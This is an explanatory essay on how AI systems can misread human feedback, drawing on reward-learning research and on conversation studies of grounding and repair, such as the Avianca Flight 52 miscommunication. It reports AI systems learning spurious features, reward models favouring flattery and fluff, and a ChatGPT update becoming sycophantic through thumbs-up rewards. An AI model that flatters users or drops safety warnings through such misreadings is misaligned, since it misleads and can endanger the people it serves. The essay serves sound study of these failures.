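# Checking what an AI learned from feedback: lessons from how people confirm and repair understanding

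## What can an AI get wrong when it learns from feedback?

Learning from human feedback shapes an AI's behaviour without written rules. A person responds to the AI's output with a score, a choice between two versions, a corrected draft or a comment, and the AI or its training process adjusts later behaviour to fit. Developers of chat assistants rely on this method because nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer. Users do this informally whenever they tell an assistant to try again.

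Feedback nearly always leaves something out. An overseer, the person who gives the feedback and has to check what the AI learned from it, may know exactly what was wrong with an answer and still press only a thumbs-down button. The AI then has to infer what the overseer wants, and this inferred preference can be wrong even if it fits every piece of feedback the overseer ever gave.

### Kinds of feedback

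*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) sorts feedback by what the person has to supply. A rating scores one piece of behaviour, say from 1 to 10, and a comparison picks the better of two. A demonstration shows the task done well, without reference to anything the AI did, while a correction improves the AI's own attempt. A description is a judgment about a feature rather than a single performance, as in "answers that do this are bad". The comments people type to assistants often amount to descriptions, with bits of the other types mixed in.

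A low rating doesn't show what the user disliked. Two out of ten could be for the tone, the length or a wrong fact. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), which examined how 32 AI products ask their users for feedback, points out that a binary vote gives little idea of which aspect of an output prompted it. People also seldom vote. In 40,000 sampled sessions with AI assistants, *UXBench* (2026) counted 65 clicks on the dislike button, against 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. So most displeasure reaches the AI as behaviour, which is even harder to interpret, since someone who asks the same thing twice may have disliked the answer or may have lost it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which has a small model learn from users' reactions, treats thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence as giving no clear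 verdict.

A comparison carries at most one bit of information. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) imagine an annotator teaching a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every query shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large one. "Large is better" and "red is better" explain every choice equally well. The researchers tested this problem in simulation on a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score outputs so that the scores can guide another model's training. Here the judgments were simulated. The reward model ranked 98% of pairs correctly when they were like those it had learned from, but only 54%, close to chance, when the colours were swapped. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, far below chance, as expected if the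 model had mostly learned to follow colour. Without images, a model trained on two tasks with a reason attached to each choice ("the cube is larger") reached 82% accuracy after the swap, compared with 60% for a model trained on the same tasks without reasons.

Demonstrations can mislead an AI even though they show the wanted behaviour directly, because they also show everything else about the example. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on correct solutions to maths problems, written in Spanish and all in capitals. The model picked up both habits and carried them over to unrelated prompts. Nothing in the data shows which habit a trainer would have wanted. When the experimenters put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before each example and left the solutions unchanged, the trained model afterwards answered in English, still often in capitals.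 *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) credits Ng and Russell with the more general observation, made in 2000, that more than one reward will usually explain the same behaviour.

A single correction can also fit several different preferences. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, describe a user who turns an AI's paragraph on the origins of farming into three terse bullet points. The user may want bullet points everywhere, bullet points only in summaries, or just fewer words.

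Comments in plain language rule out more misreadings, but not all of them. "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" specifies both what to avoid and when. Yet Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, found that models prompted with this kind of feedback also applied it in contexts where it was not relevant, which is an error of scope rather than content. Training on what people say is also difficult. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' follow-up remarks, as well as whether they were positive, helped on short questions but not on longer and more complex ones.

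### Three marked-down answers

Suppose an overseer gives a thumbs-down to three answers from a household-advice assistant, on descaling a kettle, removing a wine stain and fixing a dripping tap. Each answer runs to several hundred words, opens with a block of warnings and reaches the instructions near the end. The AI could infer that it should write shorter answers, leave out warnings, or put the instructions first. The overseer meant the last of these, and objected only to having to search for the instructions.

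All three lessons explain all three verdicts, and another success will not necessarily distinguish between them. If the AI answers an easy question in one line, the reply is short, free of warnings and direct, so the overseer's approval is consistent with every lesson. Telling the lessons apart requires a case where they favour different replies. Suppose someone asks how to get mould off a bathroom wall, and the AI has three drafts to choose from, all recommending diluted bleach.

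| Draft | Length | Warning against mixing bleach with other cleaners | Instructions | Lesson that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long | Yes, after the instructions | At the top | "Put the answer first" |
| B | Short | Yes, at the top | After the warning | "Be shorter" |
| C | Long | None | At the end, after a page on damp | "Leave out warnings" |

The same three clicks can lead an AI to wrongly learn either "be shorter" or "leave out warnings", and the second error is far more harmful. If the AI learned "be shorter", it sends draft B and the overseer complains again. If it learned "leave out warnings", it sends draft C, and a reader who already has an ammonia cleaner in the bucket makes toxic gas.

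### What a comparison records

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, r, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the answers that people chose come out as likely winners. The formula has a place for which answer won and none for why.

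Suppose the score for each of the household assistant's answers is a weighted sum of three features, each counting 1 if present and 0 if absent: short, free of warnings, and answer first. Suppose also that in every pair the overseer prefers an answer with all three features to one with none, so the two scores differ by the sum of the weights. Weights of (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) all give the preferred answer a 95% chance of winning, so the comparisons fit all three lessons equally well. But in the bathroom wall example, draft A has a 95% chance of beating draft B if all the weight is on "answer first" and a 5% chance if it is all on "short".

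In real data, the two qualities rarely go together perfectly, and a few pairs in which a long, direct answer beats a short, roundabout one would help a lot in telling them apart. Such pairs become rarer as the correlation between the qualities rises. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) shows that, for two normally distributed qualities with correlation ρ, the share of comparisons in which an answer leads on one quality and trails on the other is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. That is half of comparisons when the qualities are unrelated, and about one in seven when ρ is 0.9.

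Reward models for language do learn the wrong features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, people had picked it 65.5% of the time. That preference is mild, and it may reflect better content in the listed answers as much as a taste for lists. They then built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and asked both people and models that judge answers to choose between them. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' judgments and at −0.12 with people's, so the models rewarded qualities that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

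### Where the lesson ends up

An AI can store the lesson it drew from the three thumbs-downs in four different places, and what the overseer can see of that lesson depends on where it is stored.

Feedback given in the current conversation sits in the context window, the text a model works from while it replies. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) classes this as the model's working memory. The overseer can read all of this text, but the only part about the feedback is what the overseer wrote. Unless the AI writes out its interpretation, the overseer has to infer it from what the AI does next.

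A saved note is much easier for the overseer to check. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes text in an outside store as typically transparent and easy to edit, and anyone who opens the file can see a misreading such as "user prefers short answers". Small shifts of meaning are harder to spot. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) built a system that turns conversations into numbered rules. In their printed example, a user asks to avoid caffeine "after 2 pm", but the system saves the rule as "after lunch". They also warn that if a system rewrites its rules after every correction, a single ambiguous reply can overwrite a set that was working well. An AI could also misinterpret an accurate note, for example by taking "prefers direct answers" as permission to drop the warning about bleach.

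The overseer cannot read a reward model in this way. It consists of numerical parameters, and it is usually trained on so many people's judgments that three clicks have very little effect. But anyone with access can test it by giving it drafts A, B and C and seeing which gets the highest score.

That leaves the AI's trained weights, the parameters that produce its behaviour. The overseer cannot read these directly either, and has to go by what the AI does. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained facts about users into a model's weights and found that the model did well on recent material, lost facts as they aged, and could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. Training can also give a model habits that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company's models, beginning with GPT-5.1, developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors.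 The company traced the habit in part to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which it had unknowingly given high rewards to such metaphors. They also became more common in answers without that personality.

Even when an AI seems to have learned the intended lesson, it may have learned something unintended too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to give shorter answers by subtracting a penalty from its reward for each token (a word or piece of a word). The answers did get shorter, but the model also became overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended questions, which an overseer who checked only length would have missed. Neither problem occurred in the same training without the penalty.

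These places affect one another, since a conversation can produce a note and a reward model's scores shape weights. One thumbs-down may therefore affect several of them, and a correct note doesn't prove that a reward model learned the same thing from that click.

### Misreading, noise and bad instructions

An AI can also learn bad lessons from people's slips, such as pressing the wrong button or judging the fortieth answer of the afternoon carelessly. Metz and colleagues recall that early work on learning from comparisons simulated such slips by flipping 10% of the labels at random. At that rate, the chance that all three of the overseer's thumbs-downs were independent slips is one in a thousand, and more feedback soon outweighs such errors. But more feedback of the same kind does little to correct a misreading. When Hwang and colleagues raised the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000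 per task, performance improved only marginally for the models that had no usable reasons to learn from.

Some errors in feedback come from the raters and are systematic rather than random. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, constructs a case with three answers, A the best and C the worst, in which most raters choose the better answer in every pair but notice B's lead over C much more readily than A's lead over either. If the log-odds of the votes, in some small unit, are 1 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 5 for B over C, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 2.7 for A, 3.3 for B and 0 for C. The second-best answer is ranked first, and collecting more votes only makes the wrong ranking more certain. By the same reasoning, an even split may mean that raters missed a difference, not that they were indifferent to it.

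A bad instruction is different from a misread one. If the overseer had typed "leave out warnings" and meant it, draft C would be the correct reading, and the gas in the bathroom would be the overseer's mistake. If the AI had asked "shall I leave out warnings?", the overseer would have sincerely said yes. Real cases are not always this easy to classify, partly because people sometimes form a preference only when asked about it. In 2025 an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* lists among the likely contributors an added reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The model may have learned something users didn't mean by those votes, or it may have learned well enough what they approved of in the moment but would not have chosen on reflection.

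When an AI misreads feedback, the overseer should be able to correct it, because the overseer usually knows what the feedback meant. But the overseer may not know that the AI misread it. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its human teacher thinks it has learned, which the teacher may discover only after putting the robot to work. An AI could try to close that gap by restating the preference it inferred so that the overseer can check it, for example, "From now on I'll keep my answers shorter." The overseer could then reply that length was never the problem. But a busy overseer might say yes because shorter answers sound reasonable, so even with a restatement, the overseer may not catch the error in time.

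## How do people check that they have understood one another?

People in ordinary conversation often agree to things they misheard or answer a different question from the one they were asked, much as an overseer might carelessly say yes. They sort out many of these misunderstandings within seconds because they constantly check on one another, usually without noticing. Psychologists study this as grounding, the joint process by which people in conversation establish that they have understood one another. Sociologists who study recordings of everyday talk have focused on repair, the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding.

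### Presentation and acceptance

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, discuss a recorded exchange between two people they call Alan and Barbara. Alan asks whether Barbara and her husband have a car, stumbling slightly before the word "car". Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara then answers "no". In Clark and Brennan's view, Alan had only tried to ask his question when he finished his sentence, because Barbara hadn't yet understood him. He succeeded after the "yeah", once she was ready to answer.

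Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue in *Contributing to Discourse* that a speaker must not only utter the right sentence at the right time but also reach a mutual belief with the listener that the listener has understood. Each contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker presents an utterance for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of understanding it and expects the speaker to notice that evidence and be satisfied.

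Alan's question, including the stumble, is the presentation. The acceptance phase begins with Barbara's "have a car?" and ends only when she starts to answer and Alan takes her "no" as enough evidence that she understood the question. Her query is also a small contribution of its own, which Alan accepts with "yeah", so one contribution can contain another.

Clark and Brennan list four states that listeners may believe themselves to be in: they didn't notice that anyone spoke, they noticed but didn't catch the words, they heard the words correctly, or they understood what the speaker meant. Barbara apparently thought she had understood the part about her and her husband but had only heard the last phrase. By repeating only that phrase, she showed Alan where the trouble was. But these states are the listener's own estimate, so a listener who wrongly believes that she has understood will sincerely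 give the same evidence as one who has.

Nobody understands anyone perfectly, so people stop checking once both sides believe they have understood well enough for the purpose at hand. The theory calls this point the grounding criterion. It is lower for gossip than for a phone number, and two people can have different criteria for the same remark. In a hypothetical example from Clark and Brennan, a father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine keeps testing the boy's understanding long after the boy is satisfied with it. Because the criterion depends on what people believe, both sides can meet it and still be wrong.

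### What counts as evidence

Clark and Brennan think that speakers ordinarily look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than taking a listener's silence as understanding, because otherwise they would accept a great deal that they had little reason to accept. Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* sets out the five kinds of positive evidence that Clark and Schaefer ranked by strength. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, for a listener who has just heard "Meet me at the bank at six."

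| Kind of evidence | What the listener does | What the speaker still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keeps looking at the speaker | Whether any of it went in |
| Relevant next turn | Asks "Will Tom be there?" | Which bank the listener has in mind, and what time |
| Acknowledgement | Nods, or says "uh-huh" | What the listener took the sentence to mean |
| Demonstration | Says "Down by the river, then, after work" | Whether the listener caught the exact time |
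| Display | Says "At the bank at six" | Which bank the listener has in mind |

Listeners who nod or say "uh-huh" pass up a chance to ask for repair. This implies that they understood, but doesn't show it. Repeating the speaker's words is stronger evidence, but only that the listener heard them. Someone told to meet "at the bank at six" can repeat the phrase without knowing whether to go to the river or the high street. A paraphrase shows how the listener interpreted the words. If the speaker meant the building on the high street and the listener says "down by the river", the speaker can correct the mistake immediately. But that paraphrase leaves out the time, so it doesn't show whether the listener heard "six".

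The kind of confirmation a speaker should want depends on what is likely to go wrong. With a phone number, only the exact words matter. In British calls to directory enquiries, callers repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. Speakers also tend to split anything the listener has to get word for word into pieces, and wait for the listener to repeat each one. In one call that Clark and Brennan quote, a man gives his address as forty-nine Skipton Place and hears "forty-one" back, so he says "nine" twice and the other person corrects it. Pilots and nurses have turned this habit into a formal procedure called read-back.

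When a listener wants to check who or what the speaker means, using different words works better than repeating the speaker's. In one recording, someone mentions "that young gentleman from" the park, and the listener asks whether this is Joe Wright. Repeating "that young gentleman" would not have shown whom the listener had in mind.

A relevant next turn ranks low as evidence of understanding, but conversation depends on it more than on anything else. If every acceptance were a new presentation that needed its own acceptance, two people could never finish exchanging "uh-huhs". Clark and Brennan argue that a relevant next turn avoids this problem because it accepts what came before and moves the conversation on in one step, without a separate acknowledgement. It can expose a misunderstanding just as efficiently. In a Marx Brothers scene, Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get hold of him,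 he replies that he is ticklish, and she tries again by asking where he lives.

### Effort and the medium

Checking takes work, and people try to limit it. Clark and Brennan describe a principle of least collaborative effort, by which speaker and listener try to minimise the total work they do on a contribution, from when it starts until both accept it. People talk untidily because it often takes less work overall to offer a rough description and let the listener help than to plan a perfect one. In one experiment, a speaker identified an abstract figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone at the end. The speaker couldn't know whether the partner would see a skater in the figure, and asking was the easiest way to find out.

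How much effort it takes to check understanding depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan compare seven media by whether the two people are in the same place and whether they can see each other, hear each other, receive messages as they are produced, send at the same time, keep their turns in order, reread what was said, and revise a message before sending it. Face-to-face talk has the first six properties, while letters and email have only the last two. On the telephone, a listener can say "okay" at exactly the right moment, but a typed "okay" is hard to time and may interrupt the other person. Email writers put more work into getting the first message right, because a long delay causes no trouble, while waiting for the recipient to point out a mistake causes a lot.

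Traum reports that in a collection of spoken conversations in which pairs solved planning problems, more than 93% of substantive turns drew a response that helped establish mutual understanding. When people solved a mystery by typing in a virtual world with a shared whiteboard, only 41% of messages did. The tasks differed as well as the media, and a note that stays on a whiteboard may not need a reply. The typists may therefore have understood one another just as well, though they had fewer signs of it to go on.

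### Traum's objections

Traum had built the theory into a dialogue system and found several places where it lacked detail the system needed. The first problem he raises is that if every acceptance must itself be accepted, the acceptances would go on forever. Clark and Schaefer had suggested that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before it, so the chain eventually ends. But a program needs a rule for when to stop waiting, and the theory doesn't specify the point at which no more evidence is needed.

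He also doubts the ranking, arguing that a demonstration usually proves more than a display because it shows some understanding as well as hearing. He seems to be right for most purposes, though phone numbers are an obvious exception, so the last two rows of the table should change places.

Traum's objection to treating a relevant next turn as evidence of understanding matters more for the overseer. Someone who carries on as if nothing were wrong may have understood, or may not have noticed that anyone spoke. Traum proposes asking whether the reply would have made sense without the earlier remark. A short answer such as "Tuesday" makes no sense unless somebody asked a question, so it is strong evidence that the person heard and understood one. A reply that would have been just as relevant without the earlier remark shows at most that the person didn't object. In the household-advice example,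 the one-line answer to an easy question is weak evidence for the same reason, since the assistant might have given it without any feedback.

The two phases are also often clear only in hindsight. Suppose one person says "Move the boxcar to Corning", adds "and load it with oranges", and the other then says "ok". By Clark and Schaefer's account, this is one contribution with one acceptance. If the "ok" comes right after "Corning", there are two contributions. The two conversations are identical up to "Corning", so a program that has heard only the first instruction can't tell whether the presentation is over and a response is due.

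Traum's model labels each utterance, as it arrives, with one or more acts. An act can initiate a unit of talk, continue it, acknowledge it, repair it, request a repair or an acknowledgement, or cancel the unit. Each act moves the unit to a new state, so the program always has a current estimate of whether the unit is grounded and, if not, who has to do what. The model doesn't allow for degrees of grounding, which Traum admits is an oversimplification.

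Repeats and rewordings are also hard to classify in the model, since a listener who says "at the bank at six" could be acknowledging, correcting or asking for confirmation. Traum suggests that many of these are something in between, and work as an acknowledgement if they are right and as a request for repair if they are wrong. This makes it hard to interpret the speaker's silence afterwards. An acknowledgement needs no reply, but if the listener was asking for confirmation, silence leaves the question open.

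With a colleague, Traum later sketched a formula for whether a particular act of checking is worth the trouble:

U = GC × (G_after − G_before) / C

Here GC is how much it matters to ground this piece of information, the two values of G are how well grounded it is with and without the check, and C is the cost of checking. Suppose, on arbitrary scales, that repeating a phone number raises G from 0.6 to 0.9 at a cost of 1. If the number matters a lot and GC is 10, repeating it is worth 3. If GC is 1, repeating it is worth 0.3, and the listener may as well nod. A check adds nothing to information that is already well enough grounded, however important the information is. Traum calls the formula an initial attempt and leaves open how to measure degrees of groundedness. The formula also requires an estimate of how well grounded something already is, and people get that estimate wrong when they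 misunderstand each other without noticing.

### Who starts a repair and who completes it

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) describes how people fix trouble in conversation. It uses the term "repair" rather than "correction" because the stretch of talk that needs attention, called the trouble source, may not contain a mistake. A speaker who can't think of a name, for example, hasn't said anything wrong. People also let many audible mistakes pass.

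The person who starts a repair may not be the one who completes it. All four combinations occur in their recordings.

| Who starts it | Who completes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | Says "this year", then changes it to "this quarter" |
| Listener | Speaker | Told that Al is here today, the listener asks "He is?", and the speaker says "Well he was" |
| Speaker | Listener | The speaker can't remember Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan" |
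| Listener | Listener | The speaker says that the group were playing around, and the listener changes it to "fooling around" |

Speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, where "preference" describes how conversation is organised, not what people want. Speakers get the first chance to correct themselves during their own turn, and another just after it. Listeners usually wait until the turn is over, and often a moment longer. In one recording of children playing water tag, Steven, who is "it", counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan waits until he reaches ten before she asks, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?"

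Listeners tend to point out a problem and leave the speaker to fix it. When Ken refers to a waitress as a waiter, Al, who obviously knows the right word, says only "Wait-er?", and Ken replies "Waitress, sorry." But the researchers say that adults correct children more freely, and perhaps anyone still learning to do something.

One proposed reason listeners seldom correct others outright is that anyone who understands a remark well enough to correct it can also reply to it, and people mostly just reply. The lack of a correction is therefore poor evidence that nobody noticed the error.

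Blunt correction is common in one position, right after a listener offers a guess at what the speaker meant. A restatement would be such a guess. In one conversation, a speaker hinted at a physical remedy for trouble in the bathroom, and the listener asked whether this meant taking a laxative at night. The speaker answered, "No, suppositories." Schegloff and colleagues found that a very large share of the undisguised corrections in their recordings came straight after a check like this, often one beginning "you mean". Because the listener has only offered a guess, a flat "no" is an ordinary answer. The researchers worked from a large collection of transcripts and reported patterns without percentages. Their evidence shows that people readily reject wrong guesses in this position, but not how many they let through.

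### When the reply reveals the misunderstanding

Sometimes the speaker and the listener both think a sentence was clear, and the listener's answer is the first sign of a misunderstanding. The speaker notices and corrects it, which Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, calls third-position repair.

His clearest example comes from a civil defence headquarters, where Annie, the press officer, asks Zebrach, the chief engineer, which ones are closed and which are open. "Most of 'em," says Zebrach, and begins to point, saying "this, this". Annie breaks in to say that she means the roads, not the shelters. Zebrach says "Oh!" and, after eight seconds, starts again with the closed roads, beginning with Broadway. Zebrach had no reason to query her question, because it made sense as a question about shelters.

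Repairs of this kind usually open with "no" and end with the repair itself, often introduced by "I mean". In between, the speaker may name the misreading and reject it, as Annie did with "shelters". If the listener has taken the remark as a complaint and apologised, the speaker often accepts the apology first. For example, a woman tells her on-again, off-again boyfriend that all the people saying "maybe" to her New Year's party are bugging her, and he says he is sorry. She begins, "No, that's okay," and then explains that the party was a late idea and she can understand. This form lets her correct his misreading without making him look foolish.

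A speaker normally corrects a misunderstanding in the third turn, but the correction can come much later, because the speaker has no opportunity to make it until a reply reveals the misunderstanding. In one call to a radio show, a teenager explains why suburban kids "rob". A page and a half of transcript later, the host mentions a kid who robs a store and gets away by car. This is the first remark that shows how the host understood the word, and the caller then explains that he meant vandalism, such as breaking windows, not major crimes.

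Schegloff describes third-position repair as the last systematic opportunity in conversation to catch a misunderstanding. This opportunity is lost when the reply fits both the intended meaning and the mistaken one, because the speaker sees nothing to correct. If Zebrach had stopped at "most of 'em" and not pointed at anything, his answer would have fit roads as well as shelters, and Annie might have given the press a false report about the roads.

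Listeners occasionally notice their own misunderstanding even later. In one case, Marty, a visiting researcher, asks the receptionist, Loes, whether she has a calendar. She says yes and reaches for the one on her desk. He asks if she has one that hangs on the wall. "Oh, you want one," says Loes, who had thought he only needed to look up a date. Schegloff found only a handful of such cases, and Ekberg, in *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space*, treats an even later repair as rare. Schegloff argues that late repairs are rare because earlier opportunities for repair leave little trouble unresolved. But they would be just as rare if people never discovered most of the misunderstandings that lasted that long, and it is hard to tell from recordings of talk which explanation is right.

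### How often listeners ask

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, counted how often listeners signal trouble. They filmed families and friends talking informally in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They searched all of a 48.5-hour sample for cases in which a listener started a repair and found 2,053, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

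People used three basic types of request, alone or combined, in every language studied. The basic types made up 92% of cases on average. An open request, such as "Huh?", signals a problem without showing where it is. A restricted request, such as "Who?", asks about one part of what the speaker said. A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", asks the speaker to confirm a specific understanding. An AI that asks "Shall I keep my answers shorter?" is making a restricted offer.

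An open request such as "Huh?" takes the listener the least effort and leaves the rest to the speaker. In the recordings, open requests averaged 3.7 written characters, compared with 10.4 for restricted requests and 13.0 for restricted offers. But Dingemanse and colleagues found that people choose the most specific form they can. They estimate that the chance of a listener using an open request is 39% under ordinary conditions, 78% when there is noise during the remark, and 76% when the listener is busy with something else. If an open request doesn't solve the problem, the chance that the next attempt will also be open is only 17%. The earlier English recordings show the same move toward more specific forms. A listener who wants to know where someone's cousin teaches asks "Where", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?", and finally learns that the speaker meant a big university.

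Specific requests for clarification save work overall. "Huh?" usually obliges the speaker to repeat everything, while a restricted offer, in which the listener proposes an interpretation, needs only a "yeah" if it is correct. On average, the request and the answer together were about as long as the remark they repaired. The more specific the request, the more of this work shifts from the speaker to the listener. That is convenient for a busy overseer, but it also makes a wrong offer very easy to confirm.

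The count of one request every 1.4 minutes covers only trouble that a listener noticed and signalled, among people who knew one another well and were mostly in no hurry. It leaves out speakers' self-corrections and third-position repairs, and it can't include misunderstandings that nobody detected. It therefore shows how readily people ask when something seems wrong, but not what share of misunderstandings they catch.

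### Why misunderstandings go unrepaired

Dingemanse and Enfield (2024), in *Interactive repair and the foundations of language*, call repair an "always-available fallback option", but people don't always use it. *We're running out of fuel*, a paper about miscommunication that nobody repairs, gives three reasons. The people involved may not notice the misunderstanding, may think it does little harm, or may find it too much trouble to put right.

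The title comes from the last minutes of Avianca Flight 52, which crashed on Long Island on 25 January 1990 after circling for an hour near New York's JFK airport. The captain told his first officer to report an emergency. The first officer told the controller, "We're running out of fuel," and the controller replied, "Okay." When the captain asked whether he had told them, the first officer said yes. But he had not used either of the standard calls, "mayday" or "pan pan", and the controller concluded that the plane was short of fuel but not in immediate danger. The first officer and the controller each had some evidence that the other had understood. The "okay" acknowledged the words, but it fitted a routine report as well as a desperate one. Controllers eventually asked whether the plane had enough fuel to reach the airport, but got no answer.

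Neither side in that exchange could repair a misunderstanding it didn't know about, however high the stakes. *We're running out of fuel* suggests assuming in such situations that a misunderstanding is possible, even when nothing points to one. After the crash, US accident investigators similarly recommended that controllers watch for messages that might signal an emergency in non-standard words.

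Misunderstandings that people notice but consider harmless are far more common. A daughter starts to tell her father about a good way to get some corners out, and he finishes her sentence with "is to stick yer finger inside." She apparently had something else in mind, but she says, "Well, that's one way," and leaves it there. She could easily have corrected him, but she had little to gain from it.

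Repairing a misunderstanding takes time and effort, and it can be embarrassing. The psychologist Herbert Clark once ordered English breakfast tea in a café. The server asked, "That was Earl Grey?", and Clark said "Right", although he had noticed the error. The server had checked the order as the research on repair would recommend, by immediately offering a specific interpretation to the one person who knew the answer. Clark later wrote that people may let a misreading stand because it seems "too trivial, disrupting, or embarrassing to correct". He also said that he had changed his mind, so he may really have been ordering Earl Grey by the time he answered. The server could not have known whether Clark was ordering Earl Grey or letting a mistake stand.

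Embarrassment can stop people from speaking up even when lives are at stake. On JAL Cargo Flight 8054, the junior crew did not challenge the captain's faulty handling of the controls, and the plane crashed shortly after take-off. *We're running out of fuel* cites research that attributes their silence to norms of deference to superiors.

The three reasons also interact, since people will put up with a more serious error when it is harder to repair. But the framework only sorts cases, and its authors acknowledge having no systematic data to support it. They have to guess from the outside how much each person knew and cared, and they don't estimate how often each reason applies.

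People may also decide that clearing up a misunderstanding with the other party isn't worth the effort. Corti and Gillespie (2016) compared how people chat with humans and with machines, and found that participants were more likely to start a repair when they thought they were talking to a person. In one conversation, a participant who knows that the replies come from a chatbot, Cleverbot, remarks that its lack of a family "might explain quite a bit". Cleverbot asks, "Might?", and the participant ignores the question and changes the subject. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, and people may now expect more of them, but an overseer who doubts that an AI can take in a correction has little reason to offer one.

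## Does the comparison with conversation fit learning from feedback?

The case for having an AI restate what it learned from feedback rests on a comparison with conversation. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Feedback is a message, by which the overseer means something.
2. The AI forms an interpretation of that message, which may be wrong.
3. A restatement shows the overseer the AI's interpretation.
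4. The overseer can compare it with what they meant.
5. If the two differ, the overseer's correction replaces the wrong interpretation with the right one.

If all five hold, the overseer can correct a misreading before the AI acts on it. *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) quotes a conversation in which one person asks another for nails and has to explain which kind, and all five hold there. The same steps can apply to the three marked-down answers from the household-advice assistant.

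| Premise | The nails | The three thumbs-downs |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The speaker wants nails for hanging pictures | The overseer means "put the instructions first" |
| Interpretation | The listener thinks of fingernails | The AI infers "leave out warnings" |
| Restatement | "Fingernails?" | "From now on I'll leave out the warnings" |
| Comparison | The speaker hears that this is wrong | The overseer knows that warnings weren't the complaint |
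| Correction | The speaker says they are for the wall, and the listener answers the real question | The overseer says so, and the AI keeps the warnings but moves the instructions up |

The listener in Brennan's example paused first, so she may have sensed a problem, but an AI often has no sign of one. Brennan describes a computer user, Don, who copies two files into a folder called "public" without having created the folder. The computer saves the first file under the name "public" and then writes the second over it. Both commands are valid, so the computer has no error to report. Only Don can spot the mistake, and only if the computer asks whether to overwrite a file called "public" and he doesn't automatically type yes. An AI that has inferred "leave out warnings" is in the computer's position. All three thumbs-downs fit that lesson perfectly, so an AI that checks only when it is unsure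 won't check it.

The argument requires only that the AI's restatement match what it will do, and that the AI change when the overseer objects. The AI doesn't have to understand as a human listener does. Brennan reserves the term "common ground" for people, who can be mutually aware of what they share. *Alignment Games* (2026), which proposes repair moves for people working with AI, likewise doesn't assume that an AI has human-like commitments. Nobody has yet tested whether those moves work.

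### A click may not be a message

Someone who presses thumbs-down may just be venting. In that case the click has no intended meaning for the AI to misread, so the first premise fails.

Good evidence suggests that people who set out to teach with rewards mean something by them. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Participants responded to single steps on a scale that ran from a mild shock to a few treats. A dog that only wants treats should walk back and forth forever if it gets a treat for each step towards the house and too little punishment for stepping back. Feedback from 36 of the 39 participants contained a loop of this kind. Their treats make much more sense as a way of telling the dog that it did the right thing than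 as an incentive.

But the participants didn't all mean the same thing by a treat. One group of 15 rewarded correct steps. Another group of 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house, although most of them had written beforehand that the dog should end up at the house. So a treat could mean "good move" or "you may walk here", and a dog that correctly took the treat as a message could still misread it.

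An AI can also read too much into feedback. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that watches someone stay on the pavement and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, someone who is just going somewhere takes the grass half the time, while someone who wants to teach the robot that it is allowed always does. Suppose the robot starts out 50% confident that the grass is allowed. Seeing the person on the pavement should lower that to one in three if the person is just walking, and to zero if the person is teaching. A robot that mistakes a walker for a teacher therefore becomes certain, on very weak evidence, that the grass is not allowed.

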